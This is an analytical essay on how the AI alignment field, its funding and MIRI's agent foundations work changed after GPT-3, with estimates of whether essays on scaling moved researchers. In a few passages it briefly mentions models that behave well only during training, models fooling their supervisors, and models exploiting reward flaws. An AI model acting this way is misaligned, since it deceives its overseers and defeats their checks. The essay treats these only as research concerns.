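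In 2024 MIRI announced that its main work would be communications and policy. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments would need to stop the development of superintelligence. It built up a communications team, began some work in Washington, and set up a group to study how governments could enforce limits on AI. That year's *Shallow review* called MIRI "a policy org now." MIRI staff said that some alignment research continued, though much less than before. McAleese's list records MIRI's technical research, with 10 researchers, as ending in 2024, and counts five people in advocacy from then on.

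In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that is largely about neural networks, so MIRI had accepted that existing methods might produce a dangerous AI. Critics found it odd that the technology had changed so much while MIRI's conclusion had stayed the same. The employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular design. Yudkowsky had thought alignment would be hard even for a machine whose parts people understood, and a trained neural network is harder to understand.

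MIRI's leaders came to expect the kind of AI that the scaling writers described, but they thought the chance of aligning it was so small that they preferred to try to prevent it. Because MIRI moved toward prevention, the theorists it lost should not be counted as converts to prosaic work.

### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

Agent foundations outlived MIRI's team. Arb Research's catalogue lists four closely related programmes in 2025:

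- General agent foundations tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely. One paper, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, analysed what goes wrong when AIXI, the ideal agent that Jan Leike had once studied, is part of the world it reasons about. In the original theory, AIXI stands outside its world and cannot be damaged by it.
- Research on tiling agents asks how a system could rewrite itself, or build a successor, without losing its goals. Demski is the main researcher.
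- Natural abstractions, Wentworth's programme, is a theory of why different minds might learn the same concepts. If a network's concept of a tree matches ours, researchers might be able to find it inside the network and use it to state a goal.
- Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, and that defines what it would mean for one to be aligned with the other.

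The last three have between 5 and 23 full-time people in total, and there is no estimate for the general programme. MIRI had about 16 researchers in 2019, so the number of people in agent foundations may have hardly changed while the rest of the field grew, or it could have fallen by half.

Agent foundations researchers now work in much smaller groups, and no organisation on McAleese's 2025 list employs as many of them as MIRI once did. The list has two at CORAL, Kosoy's organisation, five at Dovetail, which Alex Altair leads, and one at Orthogonal. Dovetail's members try to express ideas such as "structure" and "agency" mathematically, hoping that others can use the results, but in 2024 it had the equivalent of only two full-time researchers on this. Other theorists work independently or have grants.

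The British government has become an important supporter of theory. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) employs five to ten people to prove what a safety method would guarantee given enough data and computing power. Such a proof might show that honest answers win a debate between two AIs if training has gone far enough. AISI's Alignment Project also aims to understand how training determines what a system does in new situations, according to its *Learning Theory* page. A model may do well on everything it was trained on and still act unsafely when the setting changes. This is theory about systems that learn, so it lies somewhere between agent foundations and prosaic alignment.

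In 2026 a newer organisation, Resolution, was also recruiting theorists. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who had worked on a mathematical account of how networks develop during training, help run it with Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018. Resolution offered one researcher a staff post in agent foundations but later withdrew the offer for reasons unrelated to the research. It also plans to automate alignment research, using AI systems like those that displaced theory from the centre of the field.

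## Did funders change what they paid for?

Funders can redirect money without retraining, so they could respond to GPT-3 more quickly than theorists. In April 2022 Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, made a group of grants for deep learning research that together were worth about twice its biggest grant to MIRI. But its total spending on AI safety was also growing, so prosaic work could gain a lot of money without theory losing any.

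*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese's survey of the field's donors, estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of everything it gave. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Grants before and after GPT-3

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for years despite doubts about its research. The first grant, in 2016, was $500,000. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* explains that staff saw value in MIRI's work but weren't convinced its approach was better than other research directions, and found its technical quality hard to judge. The yearly amount still rose with each later grant, from $1.25 million in 2017 to $3.85 million in 2020.

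Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had before, so the increase in 2020 does not mean that it had changed its mind about agent foundations. A committee on effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, set the amount by combining its members' judgements. About $1.5 million of it came from another donor, Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

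Open Philanthropy was also paying for research on learned systems well before GPT-3. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and it was already funding CHAI. The table lists its general grants to MIRI and some of its later grants to others.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| February 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |
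| April 2020 | MIRI | $7.70 million over two years |
| 2021 | CHAI | $11 million over five years |
| March 2022 | Hofvarpnir Studios, for a computing cluster | $1.4 million |
| April 2022 | Deep-learning projects, mostly at universities | $14.5 million, later $16.6 million |
| November 2022 | MATS, the training programme | $1.5 million |
| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4.0 million |
| November 2023 | EleutherAI, for interpretability | $2.6 million |

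These grants cover different periods, so yearly rates are easier to compare. MIRI received about $4.4 million a year in 2020 and 2021, including the rest of its 2019 grant. CHAI's grant comes to $2.2 million a year. If the deep-learning projects took two years, the longest Open Philanthropy normally allowed, their original combined total works out to about $7.2 million a year. The combined total was almost the same as the $14.6 million MIRI had received in four grants since 2016.

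The 2020 grant seems to be the last large one from Open Philanthropy to MIRI. If so, agent foundations lost money as well as share, but the reason isn't clear. In 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, so it needed a renewal less. MIRI's private research directions, announced in 2017, had also made limited progress by the end of 2020, which could have put off a funder regardless of its views on scaling.

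### Cotra's report on timelines

Open Philanthropy's best-known work on timelines is Ajeya Cotra's draft report. She began it in 2019, a year before GPT-3, and posted it within four months of GPT-3's release. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread the results too widely because they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Nobody had trained one, so she looked to biology for comparisons, which she called anchors. Her most important estimates took four steps:

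1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does, and assume a neural network of roughly that size.
2. Use scaling laws to work out how much data such a network would need.
3. Allow for the length of the tasks it has to learn. A language model finds out immediately whether it predicted the next word, but a system that works for an hour before anyone can score the result needs far more computation for each lesson.
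4. Project how fast chips will get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger, to find the year in which someone could pay for the training.

Other anchors were the computation a person's brain does in a lifetime and the computation done by all the brains in evolutionary history. Cotra took a weighted average of the results. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the median as 2053, while Cotra said her own median at the time was about 2050.

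She gave a lot of weight to scaling. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. She later described the model as assuming an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would produce transformative AI if scaled up by a large but not astronomical amount. Her median was thirty years away because she expected that much scaling to take that long. She did not think AI was probably missing an important idea. So a reader of the report could have long timelines and still expect AGI to be prosaic, which is the belief that matters for choosing what to fund.

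In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. Her most important reason was that she had set the bar for transformative AI too high. An AI that automated most AI research might be enough, because it could speed up the development of everything else. Training on short tasks might also be enough for such an AI, so she added an estimate for scaling a language model up to about the size of a brain. Her earlier short-task estimate had assumed tasks of about 32 seconds on average, compared with about one second for a language model. She credited discussions with Christiano, Kokotajlo and others for several of these changes. The continued success of scaling affected her forecast only modestly, because she had already assumed it.

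Even Cotra's revised date may be too late. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to her estimate of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, and had warned that this was the part she had researched least. She expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

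The 2022 revision hardly affected Open Philanthropy's budget at the time. Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory move money to AI from other causes, such as preventing pandemics. But Open Philanthropy had already wanted to spend more on AI than it was spending, and it lacked people to find and evaluate grants. She thought the revision would mainly make her more forceful when recruiting people to work on AI safety.

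### Cotra's proposal to practise on GPT-3

Cotra had made her main argument about which research to do a year earlier, in March 2021. She proposed that researchers take "narrowly superhuman" models, those with more knowledge of some subject than many of their users, and try to make them as helpful as possible. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and treatments, so it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it wrote whatever a random internet user might plausibly have written, and nobody knew how to get its best advice out of it.

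A program that plays Go would be much less useful for practice because the rules determine who has won. Health advice has no such score, and people who rate the answers may not recognise the best ones. Cotra suggested "sandwiching" the model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. Researchers would try to help ordinary users train GPT-3 as well as doctors could have trained it, and the doctors would only provide a standard for judging the result. This would let researchers find out whether their methods work before AI knows more than anyone.

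Cotra expected this work to give researchers experience and tools they would need later. It might also reveal serious failures, such as a model that behaves well only during training, before any model was capable of causing a catastrophe. She thought far more people could do this work than could do conceptual research, which was often "foggy" and required an unusual kind of inspiration. She guessed that a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months. She also expected there to be more projects to work on as companies built more and better models.

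One commenter doubted there would be an easy solution, because a business owner who knows nothing about contracts and hires a lawyer faces much the same problem as a patient consulting GPT-3. People have had centuries to solve it, yet a business owner who is also an expert in contracts would still usually get a better contract. Another commenter had the opposite worry, that researchers could simply train GPT-3 on medical advice written by experts and learn nothing about supervision. Cotra agreed that the training should not use any data from the experts. Researchers at MIRI also commented on a draft.

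She acknowledged that impressive demonstrations might attract more investment in scaling, and thought they were much more likely to do so than written arguments. By that reasoning, funding research on GPT-3 was a bigger information hazard than publishing an essay about it.

Cotra stressed that this was her personal view. Open Philanthropy was "very uncertain whether to prioritize this" and was not seeking applications. A reader asked why, saying that training with human feedback was already a standard approach. She replied that Open Philanthropy did not yet know how a push for this research compared with its other options. She also disagreed that the approach had been standard, because she thought people worried about long-term AI risk had spent considerably more time and money on other kinds of safety research.

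### The call for deep-learning projects

Seven months later, Open Philanthropy was asking for applications. The index page for its call, abergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), bears the date 28 October and lists Cotra as a co-author of the part about human feedback. Beckstead and Bergal, who ran the call, focused it on scenarios in which people build advanced AI out of large neural networks. Anyone could request up to $1 million for a project of up to two years in one of four areas:

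- Measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that exploit flaws in their reward or suddenly gain new abilities.
- Improving human feedback on tasks that are too difficult, slow or expensive for people to judge unaided.
- Interpretability, particularly methods that would still work on larger models.
- Truthful and honest AI, meaning systems that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe.

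A project on ideal agents would hardly have fit any of these. Applicants could use public models such as GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-J, and Open Philanthropy offered to pay OpenAI's charges for adapting its larger models. So EleutherAI had been right to expect safety researchers to want an open model, although by then researchers could also use OpenAI's models.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports $14.5 million in resulting grants. Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started, has a page of the same title (2022) that gives a revised total of $16.6 million and names 24 recipients. Eight worked on truthfulness and honesty, seven on human feedback, six on interpretability and two on measuring risks, while one fit none of these categories. All but one of the 24 were at universities or similar academic institutes.

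The call therefore mostly recruited academics who already worked on machine learning, and it did not need to persuade any theorists to change fields. Some recipients might have done similar research anyway, since academics had studied interpretability long before Open Philanthropy took an interest in it. Others continued with further support, such as David Bau at Northeastern University, who later received another $562,000 for two years of work on interpreting large language models.

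### Two smaller funds

The Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017, helped individuals enter the field. Its grants supported independent research or time to learn new skills, and its median AI safety grant was $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. It gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023. About 40% of its 2022 income came from Open Philanthropy, so adding the two funders' totals would count some money twice.

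The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave away money much faster. It opened in February 2022 and had given an estimated $32 million to AI safety by August. It funded both work with language models and theory, including $5 million for Ought to build Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine at Cornell to work on alignment theory. FTX went bankrupt in November, and recipients had to return many of the later donations, so the $32 million estimate may be too high.

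### The surge of 2025 and 2026

These sums are small compared with more recent ones. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives rough estimates for the main donors and uses a somewhat broader category for Coefficient Giving.

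| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | nothing | $250 million |

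Growth on this scale can shrink theory's share of funding even if no funder gives theory less money. If Open Philanthropy had kept paying MIRI $4.4 million a year, that would have been 11% of the roughly $40 million that effective altruists spent on AI safety in 2019, but little more than 1% of what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025.

Coefficient Giving also gave a larger share of its money to AI in 2025, about a third, up from about a quarter. Its total giving grew by more than half, to around $1 billion, while its AI commitments doubled. But its biosecurity grants, which have nothing to do with language models becoming AGI, also rose, from $30 million to $65 million. In both years it spent five to six times as much on AI as on biosecurity.

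Much of the new money went to neither theory nor prosaic alignment. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for projects in AI governance, including policy, law and international coordination. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits, off-switches and certificates for data centres. Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants for academic safety research in 2025. In 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to encourage ambitious new safety organisations, and EA Funds set up a Transformative AI Fund for early projects in both technical safety and governance.

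Groups working on prosaic AI alignment could still lose support. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety a final $1.9 million "exit grant", enough for it to run for about another year.

### What Open Philanthropy's staff said about their reasons

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky asked whether Open Philanthropy's views on timelines had controlled its funding. He suspected that, until ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Open Philanthropy had based its funding on the beliefs that AGI was probably at least 30 years away and unlikely to end in ruin. He thought only ChatGPT had changed this.

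The person who oversaw Open Philanthropy's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, disagreed. He had estimated about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and at least a 10% chance by 2036, and he thought the 10% was more than enough to justify urgent action. He had spent a lot of time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if transformative AI were ten, five or only three years away. He compared himself to a trader, who needs to know whether to buy a stock but not exactly what its price will be. People with the shortest timelines had urged him to fund alignment research more aggressively and work less on policy, and he still thought that would have been worse.

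Another commenter believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to projects aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years, because its staff thought they could do more about an AGI that came early. A former CHAI researcher agreed that the official estimate had made little difference to technical grants. Both are recollections from people who were close to the decisions and may want to defend them, but they fit Karnofsky's 2016 case for acting on a 10% chance. If the recollections are right, an essay that only shortened Open Philanthropy's timelines would have changed few of its technical grants.

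Open Philanthropy's advisers had also heard the case for scaling long before GPT-3. Under the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter recalled that in 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers argued for five-year timelines and promoted a "scaling-first worldview". Close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

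None of these people said a public essay about scaling had changed a grant. Cotra came closest to explaining the turn to deep learning in her March 2021 proposal, which pointed to the models themselves. She wrote that researchers had no access to models that could outperform people at tasks without a clear score until about 2019, and that most alignment researchers had chosen their agendas before then.

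## Did the writing cause the change, or did the models?

Most of the evidence suggests that the models caused the change. Public writing about scaling helped sway at least one person, Andy Jones, soon after GPT-3, but most of the field's growth came later, when newcomers could also experiment on language models, apply to new organisations and win grants. Nobody can fully separate the essays' effect from the models' effect, because the essays were about GPT-3, but one can still ask what the essays added to what people would soon have learned from GPT-3 itself.

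### What each cause would predict

Each possible cause should have moved different people at a different time.

| Possible cause | Who should have moved, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Public essays | Readers of LessWrong and Gwern's newsletter, including theorists, from June 2020 | Jones changed careers, but few theorists switched |
| Direct use of GPT-3 | Programmers with access, from mid-2020 | Volunteers started EleutherAI in July 2020, partly because access was so limited |
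| Scaling-law papers | Specialists at the laboratories, from January 2020 | Several lead authors left OpenAI to found Anthropic, but they already cared about safety |
| Private conversation | Friends and colleagues of insiders, before anyone published | Some insiders were arguing for short timelines by 2017 |
| Company safety teams | People the companies hired, starting before GPT-3 | Key researchers had moved to DeepMind and OpenAI by the end of 2016 |
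| More money | Academics and trainees, after the large grants | Open Philanthropy made its deep-learning grants in April 2022 |
| ChatGPT | Governments and newcomers, from December 2022 | The number of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025 |

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to explain the first wave of growth. Anthropic, Redwood and the Alignment Research Center had all started in 2021, and most of the 300 or so technical researchers in McAleese's 2022 count must already have been at work. ChatGPT is a better explanation for the second wave, including the British government's decision in 2023 to set up what is now its AI Security Institute. It may also have persuaded companies after two and a half years of public argument had failed to. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asserted that only ChatGPT convinced Meta's AI researchers that scaled-up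 versions of existing methods could plausibly surpass human intelligence, though that account is second-hand.

Funding helps people stay in a field, but a funder first has to decide that the work is worth supporting. The essays came too late to shape most of the best-known forecast by a funder's staff, because Cotra had nearly finished it when orthonormal and Jones published their posts. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) dates most of her work on the original report to between May 2019, three months after GPT-2, and July 2020.

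Cotra did hear from people who wrote about scaling, including Kokotajlo. *All of Andy Jones's Comments + Replies* includes a discussion between Jones and Cotra about how fast companies would increase their spending on training. Jones expected one of two very different outcomes. If a few companies could monopolise AI services, they would reinvest the revenue and might well spend $1 billion on a single training run. If competitors could easily offer the same services, companies would have much less reason to spend that much. Cotra replied that she had not thought much about short-term spending, but that the industry could end up anywhere between monopoly and perfect competition. So at least one of the writers had a funder's attention, but Jones did not persuade her on this point.

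Insiders did not need the essays. In a recorded conversation, co-founders of Anthropic recalled that GPT-2, then the scaling laws, then GPT-3 brought them together at OpenAI, as making models bigger "kept on eerily working" in project after project. One of them also remembered visiting Dario Amodei's office before the two worked together. Amodei probably talked about computing power and the number of neurons in the brain, and the visitor left thinking AI was much more serious than it had seemed. The argument was much like Gwern's, but Amodei made it privately, years earlier.

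Theorists are the best test of whether the essays changed what people worked on, because most of the other causes would have affected them less. Companies, for example, were mainly looking for people who could build things. Theorists also read LessWrong and had other work to leave. If public argument were a powerful cause, several of them should have switched to prosaic alignment in 2020 or 2021. The most likely example is Alex Turner, who read Jones's post in July 2020 and was on Team Shard by spring 2022. But his comment at the time listed reasons not to switch, and by 2022 he had seen almost two years of further progress in language models.

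### Andy Jones, from a diary entry to Anthropic

Jones's case is the clearest because a diary shows when it began. OpenAI posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. On 2 June, Gwern linked on LessWrong to his newsletter about the paper, *May 2020 News*. Jones first mentioned "AI anxiety" in the diary the next day, with a link to the newsletter.

Jones, then a machine-learning researcher in London, did not change direction immediately. On 7 July Jones released the first version of Megastep, a reinforcement learning tool that runs many simulated environments at once on graphics chips. *Are we in an AI overhang?* followed at the end of the month, and by 28 July an extract had appeared on Slashdot, a technology news site with a general readership.

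By then Jones had more evidence than Gwern's commentary. OpenAI had started letting some outsiders use GPT-3 in June, and Jones wrote under the post that this had given everyone compelling evidence. Jones was less sure what safety researchers should do about it. In the same discussion, Jones mentioned the old joke about a drunkard who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and admitted to never being able to decide whether the lesson is to look under the light or search in the dark. GPT-3 was like the area under the streetlight because researchers could run experiments on it, but the most important problems might have been elsewhere.

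In April 2021 Jones published *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which used small experiments to study how larger ones would behave. Its 2,800 agents played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. A network of about 500,000 parameters, tiny by the standards of the time, could learn to play perfectly on a nine-by-nine board, so it was possible to train many agents. In one of the paper's two evaluations, ten times as much compute raised an agent's rating by about 600 points on the Elo scale, best known for rating chess players, while each extra row and column lowered it by about 590. An agent therefore needed almost ten times as much compute to play perfectly on a board one size larger.

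This research was on scaling, not alignment, and could help a company plan a larger system as easily as it could help a safety researcher.

At about the same time, nine months after the overhang post, Jones reviewed its predictions. One mistake was treating a "massive update in response to GPT-3" as close to the median reaction, when it was a substantial outlier. Jones knew of no one else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety, even in circles where people seemed ready to do the same. Companies had also been much harder to convince than Jones expected, which Jones was "not unhappy" about.

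By 23 November 2021 Jones was at Anthropic and had published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a recruiting post. Since then Jones has built much of the company's early software for reinforcement learning, led its work on models that handle more than text, and helped train its large models. Jones also contributed to papers on finding harmful behaviour in models and training them with human or AI feedback. Some of this work is prosaic alignment, but some of it also makes Anthropic's products more capable, so counting Jones's whole career since 2020 as a gain for alignment research would be too generous.

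Jones's story shows that public writing can start the process the redirection argument describes. Jones read Gwern's commentary, became worried, changed careers and eventually worked on aligning language models. The diary entry is better evidence than a later memory because Jones wrote it at the time, but it does not show that the commentary was necessary. Jones later attributed the change to GPT-3, and a machine-learning researcher would probably have heard about the model within weeks, once outsiders began showing what it could do. However, most early reactions were dismissive, and someone who read only those might have ignored the model for longer.

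Jones was also a recruit with no work on agent foundations to give up, so the case isn't evidence about whether an essay could persuade a theorist to switch.

### How many others could there have been?

Jones found no one else who reacted this way, which suggests that such reactions were rare, but one person's acquaintances are a small sample. Suppose Jones knew 50 people who might have done the same. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none did would be 0.99^50, or about 61%. If each had a 6% chance, it would be about 5%. Jones's experience would therefore be good evidence against a rate of 6% or more, but hardly any evidence against a rate of 1%.

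Even a 1% rate could have mattered to such a small field. Gwern's newsletter had about 5,000 subscribers, and 1% of them would be 50 people, the estimated size of the whole technical field in 2020. But few of those general readers were probably as ready to change careers as Jones's acquaintances.

The headcount estimates put the technical field's growth between 2020 and 2021 at fewer than 50 people, from all causes. Some of that growth came from organisations that were already hiring. Unless many people left at the same time, or the estimates are badly wrong, the essays cannot have brought in more than a few dozen people in the first year.

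### What brought the others in?

The most direct way to find out would be to ask a large sample of safety researchers what they were doing when GPT-3 appeared and what changed their minds. Jones collected only the educational backgrounds of 24 technical staff at Anthropic. Twelve had PhDs, nine in physics, two in philosophy and one in biology. Among the other twelve, computer science was the most common degree. None of the 24 had a PhD in machine learning, although Anthropic soon hired two people who did.

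These figures suggest that Anthropic was recruiting from well outside the old safety field. They do not show why people joined, and a physicist could have come because of an essay, a model, a friend or a salary. Jones considered Anthropic unusual and did not expect its staff to resemble the wider community, but thought they reflected a general shift towards empirical work.

*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* attributes that shift to GPT-3. Jones wrote that many people in AI safety had "sat up and noticed" the model, because some of the problems they expected in dangerous future systems might already be present in it. If so, solving those problems in GPT-3 might help solve them later. Jones thought safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield", whereas previously people could only make predictions.

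Jones exaggerated, since OpenAI and DeepMind had been running experiments on human feedback since 2017, and the post was meant to attract applicants. The post also seems to contradict what Jones had written in April, when nobody else appeared to have changed careers. But many researchers can notice a model without leaving their jobs, and by November new employers such as Anthropic had started hiring, so an engineer worried about GPT-3 had somewhere to apply.

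The post also explains why engineers were needed more than new arguments. Some experiments on large models required millions of lines of custom software, and few people in safety had learned to manage projects of that size. Every engineer at Anthropic had been a very good software engineer before working on safety. Jones estimated that an engineer who already knew the relevant mathematics could learn enough machine learning to be useful after a few months of full-time work, less than the 6 to 12 months Cotra had guessed.

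Public writing still mattered, because many suitable engineers did not know they were needed. A reader asked why there was a shortage when most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area were software engineers. Jones gave three reasons: the engineers were unaware of the shortage, many had the wrong experience, and Anthropic's standards were very high. The post could fix the lack of awareness. One reader told a few friends about it, and one of them decided to apply. Jones's message to the Women in Machine Learning group (2021) made the same appeal to people outside the safety community six days later.

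That friend's application is better evidence of an effect than exists for most of the essays on scaling, although it involves only one person and may not have led to a job. The post described the work and the skills required, rather than trying to convince readers that large models might become generally intelligent. It also told readers they could judge whether they were good enough by seeing if they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library within a few weeks.

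New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Samuel Albanie, who thinks people rarely accept that scaling works just by hearing others discuss it. In his experience, a model's abilities have to shock them in a subject they know too well to be easily impressed. He saw this happen to many senior engineers only in 2025, after some had been publicly sceptical for two years. He was describing engineers in general, but if safety researchers are similar, Gwern's essay would mostly have persuaded people who were almost convinced already.

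Later public arguments for short timelines are a poor guide to what happened in 2020. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and others, attracted a lot of attention, but that does not show that anyone changed careers or made a grant. Most of their readers could also have used ChatGPT beforehand, so even those who then joined the field might have been responding mainly to the models.

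### What would a few months be worth?

Perhaps the models would have caused the shift anyway, and the essays brought it forward by some months. How much sooner each person changed depends on what would otherwise have convinced them. Reading Gwern in early June 2020 moved the change forward by a few weeks for someone who would have switched careers after trying GPT-3 that summer, and by up to two and a half years for someone who would have waited for ChatGPT.

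The field's total gain is the number of people affected multiplied by the time saved per person. About 570 more people were doing technical safety research in 2025 than in 2020. If the essays had brought all of them in three months early, the gain would be 570 × 0.25, or about 143 researcher-years. Linear interpolation between the headcounts for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2025 gives about 1,650 researcher-years over the period, so even under this very generous assumption, the essays would have added only about 9%.

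More plausibly, the essays affected a minority of newcomers. If they brought in one in ten (57 people) three months early, the gain is about 14 researcher-years, less than 1% of the total. If those 57 people arrived a full year early, the gain is 57 researcher-years, about 3%.

Early recruits may be worth more than this, because they can start organisations and train others. If the field grows by 20% a year, as Arb Research estimates, and its growth depends on the people already in it, a three-month lead makes the field almost 5% larger at any later date. But if jobs and grants limit growth, an early arrival may take a place someone else would have filled, and the gain could be close to zero.

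The possible harm has the same limit, because companies would have learned about scaling from GPT-3 even if nobody had written an essay about it. But a very small acceleration is enough to cancel a small gain. If 3,000 people are working on alignment when AGI arrives, getting there two days sooner loses about 16 researcher-years, more than the 14 gained by bringing in 57 people three months early. With 620 people, the acceleration would have to be a little over a week to cancel the gain.

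## Was prosaic alignment the right place to send people?

These sums count a year of prosaic work as a year of useful work. If the work was worthless, bringing people in early gained nothing, and any speed-up from the publicity was a pure loss. MIRI's researchers were the most prominent doubters, but in March 2021 they commented on a detailed plan for experiments on GPT-3 and were friendlier than its author expected.

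### MIRI's comments on Cotra's draft

In a draft of her proposal to practise on GPT-3, Cotra wrote that most MIRI researchers probably considered such work very unpromising or even harmful. Yudkowsky replied that this was unfair. Every year or two he asked Chris Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, whether Olah had all the resources he could use, and Yudkowsky wished Open Philanthropy could spend a billion dollars on that research. Cotra changed the passage to describe Yudkowsky's view as "cautious relative optimism", and he endorsed the new wording.

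Yudkowsky liked the proposal because it pointed to a bigger problem. GPT-3 had clearly learned a lot about medicine, but nobody knew where in the network that knowledge was or how to make the model use it. He thought that if an AGI were still that opaque when it surpassed people, everyone would die immediately. So he had more hope for research into how networks work internally than for more training on people's ratings, which changes what a model does without showing how it does it. He also advised Cotra to describe the problem and let applicants choose the method, because 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning don't work especially well.

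He saw some value in sandwiching, where non-experts supervise a model and experts check the result. It could show whether a method keeps a model from fooling people who are easily fooled, while others can still catch it. But he warned against assuming that the same method would work on an AGI. It might have worked only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or because the model's surroundings stayed the same between training and testing, whereas a powerful system could change its surroundings.

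Cotra and Yudkowsky disagreed most about time. Cotra thought that experiments might help someone find a clean solution, a fairly simple algorithm that keeps working however capable the system becomes. Yudkowsky answered that this was impossible: "Not for us, anyways." He said a textbook from the future might contain such an algorithm, but the field had needed decades just to replace one simple component of neural networks with a better one.

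A reader objected that ideas like that arrive partly by luck. Suppose an insight takes 30 years on average and is equally likely to turn up at any time. The chance of finding it within five years is 1 − e^(−5/30), or about 15%, which fits the reader's guess of 10% to 20%. Another reader replied that a clean solution would need several insights. If the chances are independent, the probability falls to about 2% for two insights and 0.4% for three. This is a good argument against counting on a clean solution before AGI, but it applies to agent foundations as much as to experiments.

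Hubinger, who was then at MIRI, was more worried about wasted effort. He thought getting good medical advice out of GPT-3 would take a lot of engineering that only mattered for medicine, so he preferred trying to make the model answer truthfully. Cotra replied that people who set out to make a model honest might only correct mistakes that anyone can spot, while the hard case is a model that knows more than they do. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

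He also thought researchers would probably get practical experience with such models whether or not anyone encouraged them. Cotra, the best-known advocate of the shift, partly agreed. She guessed that without a deliberate push, the work would start a couple of years later and there would be less of it.

### Did the field choose the easy problems?

Yudkowsky was harsher about the field as a whole six months later, in the chat transcript *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). One participant in the argument that followed understood his main objection to be that most alignment research did not address the core problem, which would kill everyone unless somebody made a big theoretical breakthrough. Yudkowsky did make exceptions, naming Christiano and Stuart Armstrong among the people doing unusually good work.

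Soares later made the objection more specific by predicting a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities start to extend to nearly everything but its good behaviour does not. Methods that worked until then would probably fail, in which case successful experiments on weaker systems would give false comfort. Soares thought current research proposals mostly neglected this problem.

John Wentworth relied on Soares's argument in his December 2024 postmortem on the alignment field. He argued that selection favours easy problems over the ones that matter. This can happen even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 newcomers divide evenly between a central problem and an easier one. Within two years, 10% of those on the central problem have a result, compared with 60% of those on the easier one. If funders renew grants only for people with results, 5 researchers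 remain on the central problem and 30 on the easier one. The central problem's share has fallen from 50% to 14%, and another round at the same rates would bring it below 3%.

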